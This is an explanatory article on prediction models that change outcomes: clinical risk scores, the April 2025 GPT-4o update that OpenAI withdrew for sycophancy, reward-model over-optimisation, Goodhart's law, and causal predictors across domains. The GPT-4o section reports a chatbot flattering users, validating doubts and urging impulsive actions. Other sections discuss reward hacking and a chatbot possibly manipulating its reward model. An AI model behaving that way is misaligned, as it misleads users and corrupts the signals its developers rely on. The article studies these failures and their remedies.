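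A score can also become less accurate because it helps patients. Suppose that without treatment, 20 of 100 patients with poor prospects survive, as do 80 of 100 with good prospects. A hospital then uses the score to choose the first group for treatment, and 50 of them survive. The AUC falls from 0.80 to 0.66 because treating the patients the score identified saved 30 lives. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a similar case, a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone and blood pressure doesn't drop, the model appears to have exaggerated the risk, and a hospital might withdraw it for poor accuracy even though it worked.

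Whether a change in AUC is good or bad news therefore depends on who received the treatment before and who receives it now:

| Who is treated under the score | Who was treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with good prospects | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with good prospects | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with poor prospects | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
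| Patients with poor prospects | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |

The table applies to a simple setting with two groups of patients, an earlier treatment policy that was the same for everyone, and no change in the mix of patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend it only for judging a score after a hospital has adopted it without a proper test.

Calibration is more informative here. The score predicted 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% survived. An analyst who compared the two figures would notice the gap. Under the same assumptions, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a score can stay calibrated after a hospital adopts it only if it changed nobody's treatment, or changed treatment only where treatment has no effect. Perfect calibration both before and after adoption therefore suggests that the score did not change patients' outcomes.

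However, the standard response to poor calibration is to retrain the model on recent data. In the example, retraining would lower the forecast for fast-growing tumours from 50% to 20%. The forecasts would then match the outcomes, so poor calibration would no longer serve as a warning, but the treatment policy would stay the same. In the terms of the previous section, the retrained score is stable.

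Balcarcel and colleagues show how this could continue over several rounds. In their hypothetical case, a hospital offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%. The model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. This patient and others like them don't get ECMO and die, and the retrained model predicts a 0% chance for such patients. If the machines later improve enough to save these patients, the hospital will never learn this from its records, because none of these patients receive ECMO.

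The same difficulty arises without machine learning when doctors make decisions about patients in a coma. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) discusses cases in which doctors predict a poor outcome and withdraw life support because of it, and the patient then dies. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that some of these predictions change the outcome, while others change only how the patient dies, because the patient would have died anyway. A hospital's records look the same in both cases, so doctors can't learn from them how often they were wrong.

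None of this shows how often prediction models cause such harm, because the radiotherapy and ECMO cases are hypothetical and van Amsterdam and colleagues used only simulated data. But doctors do use scores this way. The Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, for example, is meant to spare patients with poor prospects from treatment that their doctors expect to be futile. If that expectation is wrong for some of these patients, doctors can't tell from the survival figures alone.

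### Unexplained drugs and unexplained predictors

The asthma case is often used to argue for models that people can read. The philosopher Alex John London disagrees, and Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) set out his position in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* before criticising it. London argues that it matters more to a patient that a treatment works than that the doctor can explain it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it works, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" because a less accurate model puts patients at risk.

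*The AI/ML Wars* (2022) reports that Babic and colleagues oppose attaching after-the-fact explanations to black-box models. For high-stakes medical decisions, they would rely on well-designed clinical trials instead.

The history of medicine gives this view some support, because plausible mechanisms have often misled doctors. For decades surgeons preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that less drastic operations worked as well.

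The opposing view is that a trial result is hard to apply elsewhere if nobody knows why the treatment worked. Gelman (2025) argues in *When thinking about causal inference, mechanistic or process models are important* that knowing a causal effect is rarely useful without a model of the mechanism. Most effects are small and hard to measure precisely from data alone. They also vary between people, and researchers nearly always want to apply the result to people outside the study. A reader's comment on the essay gives the example of drugs that lower cholesterol. Doctors adjust the dose, or add a second drug, according to how far a patient's cholesterol has fallen. If the trials had recorded only deaths and heart attacks, doctors would know that the drugs work on average but would have much less information to guide an individual patient's treatment.

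The lithium trials tested the effect of giving people lithium. An accuracy study tests a model's predictions but not the effect of acting on them, so the pneumonia model and the radiotherapy score would both pass one. London's analogy with drugs therefore supports using a black box only after a trial has shown that patients do better when doctors use it.

Researchers found the asthma error by reading the rules, before any patient was at risk. A trial of the pneumonia networks might have exposed it, but only after some asthmatic patients had been sent home and died. The trial might also have missed the error, because asthmatic patients were a minority and the average result could have been favourable if the new policy had protected enough other patients from the dangers of a hospital stay.

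Inspecting the radiotherapy score, on the other hand, would not reveal the problem. The score has one input, and the correlation it relies on is real and makes medical sense, since people with fast-growing tumours do die sooner. The harm arises because the model leaves out how tumours respond to radiation. A trial would reveal this harm, and an oncologist would notice it by asking which patients benefit from the treatment.

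People who can see the patterns in a readable model still have to work out what causes them. In the pneumonia model, the estimated risk of death jumps at about age 67 and again at about 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may cause the first jump by changing people's health insurance or activity. They suggest that the second may occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or that it may be an artefact. They also call for further investigation of the patterns for chest pain and chronic lung disease before anyone changes the model.

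Gelman's point about generalisation applies even more to predictors than to drugs. An aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital, whereas a score depends on how local staff record their work and respond to alerts. This may be one reason the accuracy of the first Epic Sepsis Model varied so much between hospitals. A hospital that knows the mechanism knows what to check. The asthma pattern should reappear wherever asthmatic patients go straight to intensive care, but a hospital that treats them like other patients should expect a different pattern.

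How much accuracy a readable model loses depends on the data. Hatherley and colleagues cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for structured records whose inputs have a natural meaning. The results of Caruana and colleagues are consistent with this. On a second task, predicting which of 100,823 patients would return to hospital within 30 days, their readable model had an AUC of 0.783, compared with 0.784 for the best black box they tried. But the readable model had more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to check one by one, so they examined the most important terms for individual patients, which could leave an error like the asthma one undetected.

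Hatherley and colleagues add the practical argument that experts tend to reject advice from an algorithm they can't understand, even after seeing it perform well, and that an accurate model helps nobody if doctors ignore it. The researchers accept that black-box models could bring large benefits, and object only to putting accuracy first in every case.

For a score that directs treatment, a trial is more important than a readable model, because only a trial measures what happens to patients. But when a readable model is about as accurate as a black box, as it was for pneumonia, choosing the readable one makes it easier to find errors before the trial begins.

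### Decisions that need only a forecast

Many uses of a prediction need no causal knowledge. An insurer can set premiums from the original pneumonia model, a hospital can forecast how many beds it will need next week, and a doctor can tell a patient how people like them have usually fared with standard care. These forecasts are useful as long as care continues as before. Balcarcel and colleagues agree that a model used only to estimate risk may not need causal methods. They warn that this changes once the estimate influences treatment, even indirectly, and especially when the outcome comes long after the prediction.

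A forecast can also be enough to choose whom to treat if the people at highest risk benefit most. If a drug prevents a quarter of heart attacks at every level of risk, it prevents 5 per 100 people with a 20% risk but only 1 per 100 people with a 4% risk. Ranking people by risk then also ranks them by benefit. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider this pattern realistic for cholesterol-lowering drugs, which they expect to help everyone and to help people at high risk most.

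This shortcut has two requirements. First, the model must predict the risk without treatment. If many of the high-risk people in the training data were already taking the drug, the model will underestimate the risk of others like them, the same error as in the asthma example. Second, the benefit of treatment must increase with risk, which may not be true of ECMO. Balcarcel and colleagues write that a high risk of death may mean ECMO is futile for a patient with end-stage heart failure who cannot have a heart transplant, whereas transplant recipients may benefit from it despite a high risk.

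When these requirements aren't met, a doctor needs an estimate of the effect of treatment. They aren't met in decisions about which pneumonia patients to send home, which patients to reserve radiotherapy for, and how to ration ECMO.

### Randomised trials of prediction-guided care

The most direct way to find out whether a score helps patients is to give it to some doctors, chosen at random, and not to others. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial, which randomises groups of patients through their caregivers. One reason to randomise whole teams or hospitals is that a doctor who sees the score for some patients may start to treat the others differently too. In the radiotherapy example, 65% of patients would survive in the hospitals without the score and 50% in those with it, so the trial would reveal the harm even if nobody understood the score or knew how tumours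 respond to radiation.

Such trials need many patients, because people treated in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes. With m patients per hospital and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

If outcomes for patients in the same hospital have a correlation of only 0.02, 4,000 patients spread evenly across 20 hospitals provide about as much information as 800 independent patients. Balcarcel and colleagues also note that a trial can take several years from planning to publication, and by then changes in patients or treatments may have made the model outdated.

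Genin and Grote (2021), in *Randomised Controlled Trials in Medical AI*, counted only a handful of randomised trials of medical AI and noted that studies in the field tend to measure substitutes for the outcomes that matter to patients. Four years later, Balcarcel and colleagues still found little evidence that prediction models improve outcomes in intensive care, although many of the models are highly accurate. High accuracy has therefore not been a reliable sign of benefit, but the lack of evidence doesn't show that the models fail, since few hospitals have adopted them.

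*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reviews several trials from other fields. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, advising guided by student data raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. The students received extra advice as well as predictions about their progress, so the gain reflects the whole programme, and advisers who chose students by a simpler rule might have achieved some of it. An observational study of a system that predicts which Wisconsin pupils will drop out of school suggested that the system had little or no effect.

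In another trial, randomly chosen caseworkers received a tool for helping jobseekers. Unlike an ordinary risk score, the tool estimated the causal effect of each available training or employment programme, and it recommended the best one. The caseworkers largely ignored its recommendations. Because a trial with that result provides little evidence about whether the recommendations were good, Balcarcel and colleagues want hospitals to record how often clinicians follow a model's advice.

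## GPT-4o in April 2025: training a chatbot on predicted user approval

A hospital that acts on a risk score changes who gets treated. A chatbot developer can go further and use a predictor as the target for training another model. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the language model then behind ChatGPT, that it had trained partly on a new signal of users' approval. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the pursuit of human approval through replies that look preferable without being better.

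### Reward models

No formula can tell whether the answer to an open question is good, and people are too slow to rate every answer that a training run produces. Developers therefore train a reward model, a predictor of human judgement that takes a prompt and a reply and outputs a score r. The training data are usually pairs of replies to the same prompt, with a record of which one a person preferred. Training adjusts the scores until the formula

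P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

fits the recorded choices as well as possible. If reply A scores one point more than reply B, the model predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. The label is a person's choice, which is itself a proxy for the quality of the reply.

The chatbot then goes through reinforcement learning. It writes replies to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write its goal as maximising

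average reward − (1/β) × KL

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the chatbot's probabilities for different replies have moved from their starting point. A larger β allows more movement. A simpler method, best-of-n sampling, leaves the chatbot unchanged. The chatbot writes n drafts, and the user receives the one with the highest score.

### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a training process with reward signals for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, among other things. The weights on these signals shape how the chatbot behaves. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

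Before the release, the update did well on most of OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions. The small number of users who got the new version in an A/B test also seemed to like it. Some of the in-house experts who tried the model felt its behaviour was "slightly off", and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. The company released the update based on the evaluation and A/B test results, despite the experts' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

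The A/B test was a poor check on this problem. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on all three.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that users complained the model had become obsequious. Besides complimenting users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, after two days of monitoring user feedback and internal signals, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous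 version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's accounts establish what the company changed, what its tests showed and how the released model behaved, but not which change caused the flattery. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, stated without qualification that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback, which made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous". In a longer account three days later, OpenAI was more cautious. Its early assessment was that each of the changes may have contributed. It believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings had probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

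Press reports dropped some of these qualifications. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), written after the first account, describes the weight on thumbs-up signals as a key cause. That is plausible. Testing it directly would mean training the same update without the new signal and comparing the two models, but OpenAI reported no such comparison in either account.

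### Searching for the predictor's mistakes

Flu Trends lost accuracy because people's searches changed for reasons unrelated to the model's weaknesses. That kind of drift can push errors in either direction, but training against a reward model pushes them toward scores that are too high. A reply can score high because people would like it or because the reward model overestimates how much they would, and training for high scores favors both kinds of reply. The reward model also helps shape the replies it will later score, which makes this a case of performative prediction. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, therefore separates the question of whether a reward model fits past preferences well from the question of whether it is safe to use as a training target.

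Suppose a user states a false belief, and 20% of the chatbot's replies agree with it while 80% correct it. The reward model scores every agreeing reply slightly above every correcting one. With best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes n drafts and sends the one with the highest score, so the user gets a correction only if all n drafts are corrections. The chance of an agreeing reply is therefore 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 20% with one draft, 59% with four and 97% with sixteen. Because only the ranking matters, a small scoring error in this direction has the same effect as a large one. If one in a hundred comparisons in the test data is between an agreeing reply and a correcting one, the error lowers the reward model's accuracy by at most one percentage point.

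Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for reinforcement learning. Let A be 1 for a reply that agrees with the false belief and 0 for one that doesn't. When β is small, training changes the share of agreeing replies by about

β × Cov(A, r)

where Cov is the covariance across the original chatbot's replies. Agreement therefore becomes more common if agreeing replies score higher on average. The effect nearly vanishes if the original chatbot almost always corrects the error, because there is little agreement to select. With stronger optimisation the average is no longer a safe guide, since a few agreeing replies with extremely high scores can outweigh it.

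In April 2025, however, predicted approval may have matched real approval, because the users in the A/B test did seem to like the new version. The larger gap may have been between users' approval and their interests, which even a perfect predictor of thumbs-up ratings would not have closed.

### Four ways a proxy fails under selection

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control, a point close to the Lucas critique. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms now named after Goodhart.

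*Regressional* failure comes from noise. Suppose a reply's score is its true quality plus an independent error, for instance because some raters happened to be in a generous mood. The top-scoring replies then tend to be both good and lucky. If quality and error are normally distributed, the expected gain in quality is the gain in score multiplied by

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

When the variances are equal, half of the apparent improvement is real. Choosing the option with the highest score is still the best policy, but the result will be worse than the score suggests.

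This reassurance depends on very large gaps between the proxy and the goal being rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends on the tail of the gap's distribution. When very large gaps are relatively common, pushing the proxy too far can do harm rather than merely stop helping.

*Extremal* failure occurs when selection pushes the proxy into a range where nobody has checked its relation to the goal. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model learns to score length highly, and the chatbot then writes answers longer than any that people rated. The researchers had seen chatbots produce very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. *Embedded Agency*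 (2019) describes this mechanism as harder to anticipate than noise, because behaviour can change sharply as optimisation gets stronger.

In *causal* failure, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but a chatbot that pads its answers makes them longer but no more informative, even if no answer is longer than those in the training data.

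*Adversarial* failure requires another party with different aims. Manheim and Garrabrant's example, which may be a legend, is a reward for dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. A chatbot that deliberately manipulated its reward model would be a modern equivalent. Gao and colleagues thought the models of 2022 were too weak to do this, but that later models might be able to, and that Gao and colleagues' measurements might then no longer apply.

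*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful, and that noise does not seem to be what Goodhart had in mind. The classification still helps in choosing a remedy. Collecting more ratings per reply reduces noise but would not stop a chatbot from padding its answers. To detect padding, a developer could ask people to compare longer and shorter answers with the same content.

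OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update fits causal failure best. Users often give a thumbs-up to a helpful answer, but flattery can also earn one without making the answer more helpful. However, the company has not published data that would rule out the other mechanisms. For example, the update may have made answers more flattering than any that users had rated.

### The rise and fall of true reward

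Finding the point at which optimisation starts to do harm requires knowing people's true preferences at every stage of training, and collecting enough human ratings for this is expensive. Gao and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. The team used these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked its proxy and gold scores.

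The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. With d for the square root of KL, and R for the gain in gold score, these curves fitted the results:

Best-of-n sampling: R = d(a − b × d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls back to zero gain at twice that distance. For best-of-n sampling, KL equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, so distance grows very slowly with the number of drafts. If a were 1 and b were 0.25, the gold score would peak at about 150 drafts and return to its starting level at about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 drafts, then confirmed it with up to 60,000, which is a stronger test than fitting a curve to existing results.

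Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal failure. Noise alone cannot explain it, because if the proxy's errors were independent of the gold score and either normally distributed or tightly bounded, a higher proxy score would always mean a higher expected gold score. Consistent with extremal failure, b was smaller for larger proxies, which they interpret as greater robustness to unfamiliar replies. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance.

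Two other results were less expected. A larger language model gained less from optimisation because it started with a higher gold score, but its score peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point as a smaller model's. A KL penalty worked only like stopping early. It kept the language model closer to its starting point but did not improve the gold score at any given distance. The team warned that the result for the penalty could depend heavily on the training settings.

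Their formula also predicts how much it helps to collect fresh labels during training. If developers split the same total distance into k rounds and train a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by b × d × ln k. This assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round, which the team did not test.

The experiment's main limitation is that its labels come from the gold model rather than from a person. It measures the gap between a proxy and the source of its labels, but not any gap between those labels and what people want. If OpenAI's explanation is right, much of the trouble in April 2025 came from the second gap.

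### What more ratings can buy

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. In their theoretical model, the gain in true reward is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true reward among possible replies, K is the limit on KL, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all replies that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the ceiling, so extra optimisation doesn't raise it when data are the limit, and vice versa. The ceiling rises slowly with more data because of the logarithm and the square root. With p = 1 and no limit on KL, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 37%.

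They tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, trained on labels without noise, the peak gold score followed the square root of ln M with an R² of 0.992. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well (0.990), so the experiment supports slow growth more firmly than the exact formula. The practical advice is to let K grow in step with ln(pM), because a chatbot that moves further than its data support risks over-optimisation. Like the earlier study, this one used simulated preferences.

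### Reward models that favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues looked for the bias itself in publicly available reward models. They used factual prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a reply, and for each prompt they generated 64 replies that endorsed the user's error and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the replies that agreed with the user scored higher on average. Increasing n in best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, as their theory predicts.

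Shapira and colleagues trace the bias to the people who rate the replies, who may prefer a supportive reply or share the user's mistake. They conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply. They have not tested this, but ChatGPT users who give a thumbs-up are rating replies to their own prompts.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) studied how users rate accurate chatbots. They tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini with different instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first was accurate 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version with no special instructions and 8.7% for the one told to agree at all costs. About 400 people then discussed policy questions with one of the four versions or used it to improve their emails. They rated the accuracy-first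 version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three.

Ratings like these would steer training away from the most accurate version. But the flattering versions did not score significantly higher than the version without special instructions. Participants may also have disliked the accuracy-first version's manner rather than its accuracy.

### Remedies

Shapira and colleagues' most direct remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement. In the example above, it would equal the difference in score between agreeing and correcting replies. They have proved this result but not tested the penalty in training, though they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. The method needs a program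 that can recognise agreement, which is often only implied. That program is another predictor, and training may exploit its errors too.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists more general measures. Developers can limit how far the chatbot moves from its starting point, cap or reshape the reward, and restrain the choice among drafts. The survey recommends combining these measures, because weaker optimisation does not repair an unreliable reward, and a reshaped reward can still fail under strong enough optimisation. None of them addresses a rating that is itself a poor guide to people's interests.

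Developers need checks that don't rely on the user approval used in training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends fresh human judgements, adversarial prompts and safety tests in addition to the reward score. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to long-term satisfaction and allow concerns about behaviour to block a release even when A/B tests look good. Under that last rule, the experts' unease could have stopped the April update.

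### Flattery in current systems

Recent models show little sycophancy on simple tests, but *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) concludes that these tests have become too easy. In its tests, sycophancy rates were 0% in 22 of 24 combinations of model, prompting method and test type, though the samples were very small.

Results differ in longer conversations. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, had a simulated user put pressure on eight recent models over five messages, for example by insisting on a claim or appealing to personal experience. Depending on the model, it gave way or flattered the user in 26.2% to 64.4% of 390 scenarios, and 94% of the failures that the automated judge cited came after the first reply. These rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because the team built two versions of each scenario and kept the one that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models,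 failed if it failed only one.

Instructions to put accuracy first sharply reduced sycophancy but made the replies colder. A reply was "cold" if it failed to acknowledge what the user had shared, misrepresented it, or overrode the user's choices. Coldness was measured on a separate set of 110 scenarios. The table gives results for two of the models.

| Model | Sycophantic, ordinary prompt | Sycophantic, accuracy prompt | Cold, ordinary prompt | Cold, accuracy prompt |
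|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4% | 3.1% | 0.9% | 15.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 7.4% | 5.5% | 41.8% |

A third prompt, which asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth, lowered sycophancy to 8.2% and 24.9% without making either model colder. Pulipaka and colleagues tuned this prompt on their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. Still, the results show that the models can hold a position under pressure, although they often don't by default.

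Evidence on the trend since 2025 is mixed. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies. All of them gave more considerations supporting the user than opposing them, and newer models were neither better nor worse than older ones. This imbalance is not always a fault, since the user may be right. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that sycophancy in Google's Gemini models rose from version 2.0 to 2.5, then fell in 3.0. The models were especially sycophantic when asked for praise, perhaps because models learn to refuse harmful requests but get no comparable training against giving compliments.

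Pulipaka and colleagues write that nobody has yet established a way to fix sycophancy during training, and cite studies in which even carefully filtered training data produced it. They also ask developers not to use their automated judge as a reward model, because a chatbot trained that way would learn to match how the judge applies ten rules rather than learn the behaviour those rules describe.

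## Sixteen prediction tasks: do models restricted to causes hold up better?

Many of the predictors described so far failed because they relied on effects of the outcome or on signals that merely accompanied it. An obvious remedy is to give the model only causes of the outcome, in the hope that it will keep its accuracy in a new hospital, state or year, even if it is less accurate where it was trained.

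The reasoning, as with the kiosk's new bus line, is that a change to one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. As long as the outcome Y responds to its direct causes as before, a model that uses all those causes stays correct, even though Y's relation to other variables may change.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* states the strongest form of this claim as a theorem. Over all possible environments, a predictor that uses any non-causal signal has a higher worst-case error than necessary, while one that uses only the causal inputs achieves the minimum. The first result holds because the paper counts a signal as non-causal only if its relation to Y changes in some environment, but the theorem doesn't establish how often such environments occur in practice. The second result requires the data to include every direct cause of Y.

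### Searching for causes by comparing environments

Most data sets don't come with a list of causes. Two well-known methods look for causes by comparing environments, such as hospitals or years, assuming that causal relations are the ones that stay the same.

Jonas Peters and colleagues introduced invariant causal prediction in 2016. It tests every subset S of the inputs for whether

P(Y | inputs in S) is the same in all training environments

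and keeps only the inputs that belong to every subset that passes. The true set of causes should pass, so an input found in all the passing subsets is very probably a cause. The aim is to avoid naming false causes, even if the method misses some real ones.

Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in the paper with the cows and camels, doesn't select individual inputs. It learns a representation φ, a summary of the inputs, together with a final predictor w that works from that summary:

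minimise Σ Rₑ(w ∘ φ), where w must also be the best possible predictor from φ in each environment e

Here Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. If cows stand on grass in 90% of the photographs from one country and 60% of those from another, the best use of the background differs between the two, so a summary that includes the background violates the condition. Because the exact problem is hard to solve, programs usually minimise a penalised version:

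Σ [Rₑ(h) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w × h) at w = 1)²]

The slope shows whether scaling all the model's predictions h slightly up or down would reduce the error in environment e. If it would, the model isn't yet the best for that environment, and the penalty, weighted by λ, pushes it to change.

Both methods can fail even with unlimited data. If the training environments never disturb a proxy, its relation to the outcome is as invariant as a causal one, and neither method has a basis for excluding it. With only one environment, the condition in invariant risk minimisation has no effect. If an unrecorded cause or the outcome's own mechanism changes between environments, the outcome's relation to its recorded causes changes too, and invariant causal prediction may reject every subset of variables. Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues identified further failures of invariant risk minimisation in 2021, and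 other researchers have since proposed several modified versions.

### Sorting inputs into causes and effects

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) used published research and a doctor's advice to decide which inputs were causes, rather than trying to discover this from the data. They took 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The data set for each task is a table with one row per case, and the rows are divided into domains. They trained and tuned models in some domains and tested them in another.

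An input counted as causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it. The arguably causal inputs included all of these, plus inputs that probably both affect the outcome and are affected by it, and inputs whose effect on the outcome is plausible but uncertain. An input was anti-causal if the outcome almost certainly affects it and it has no plausible effect on the outcome. For diabetes, the four causal inputs were education, past smoking, sex and marital status. Body weight was only arguably causal because insulin treatment can increase it, and high blood pressure was anti-causal.

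| Task | New domain | All inputs | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High or low income | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Unemployment | People without a high school diploma | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Voting in a presidential election | The South | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| High blood pressure | People who are overweight or obese | 18 | 14 | 5 |
| Death in hospital | Patients insured by Medicare | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

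They tried many learning methods on each set of inputs, from ensembles of decision trees to neural networks, and trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison.

### Results

In all 16 tasks, the models with all inputs had the best accuracy both in the training domains and in the new one, within the margin of error. Models limited to arguably causal inputs came second, and those limited to causal inputs came last. The size of the advantage varied a great deal between tasks. On the income task, the best models were roughly 20 percentage points more accurate in New England than a rule that always gives the more common answer. On a sepsis task, the whole range of accuracy was less than one point.

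The models with all inputs also tended to lose less accuracy in the new domain, so the causal models generally did not make up for their lower accuracy with greater stability. The models with all inputs had a significantly smaller loss in 7 tasks. The causal models had a smaller loss only when predicting deaths in hospital, because they predicted survival for practically everyone.

Adding anti-causal inputs (effects of the outcome) to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks that had them. This was true even though the anti-causal inputs were useless on their own, and in two of the tasks models that used nothing else did extremely badly in the new domain. For example, the number of weeks a person worked last year doesn't cause unemployment today, but it is good evidence of unemployment both among people with a diploma and among those without one.

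The automated methods did no better than the hand-made lists. Invariant risk minimisation and related methods could be used on the eight tasks with enough training domains, and none beat an ordinary model with the arguably causal inputs. Invariant causal prediction identified at least one cause in only one of the six tasks for which Nastl and Hardt report results. An older method, the PC algorithm, classified weeks worked as a cause of unemployment.

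To check whether a few misclassified inputs could explain the results, the researchers removed causal inputs one at a time, added others to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets of inputs in each of 14 tasks. Subsets clearly beat the full set in only one task, predicting whether a pupil would answer a question correctly in an online learning program. Accuracy at new schools rose when the model lost the input for the skill being tested (such as rounding), even though that skill is one of the clearest causes in the study. The mix of skills differed greatly between the training schools and the new ones, so the models may have had to extrapolate from few examples.

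### Weak causes and mild shifts

The results are strong evidence that an analyst with one of these data sets would do better to keep all the inputs. They are weaker evidence about causation, partly because the causal models had limited inputs. For deaths in hospital, the five causal inputs were age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight, and a doctor would not expect to predict death from these without knowing what was wrong with the patient. In 7 of the 16 tasks, the causal models did little more than predict the more common outcome. In theory, a model that has all the direct causes will be stable, but no model in the study is known to have had them all.

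Including the arguably causal inputs reduces this problem but blurs the distinction between causes and other inputs. For deaths in hospital, the arguably causal inputs include vital signs, which are proxies for the patient's condition but also influence treatment. Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that their lists are approximations and that unrecorded common causes may affect both the inputs and the outcome. The checks on single inputs can't rule out a systematic error of this kind.

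The shifts were also mild compared with those in the theorem. New England differs from the rest of the United States, but hours worked still go with income there. Nastl and Hardt simulated stronger shifts in an artificial system with causes, effects and common causes of both. Using all inputs was best in nearly every case. The causal model did better only when the shift was large and affected nothing but the effects of the outcome. Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues have argued that many standard tests favour ordinary training because their shifts leave the accidental correlations intact.

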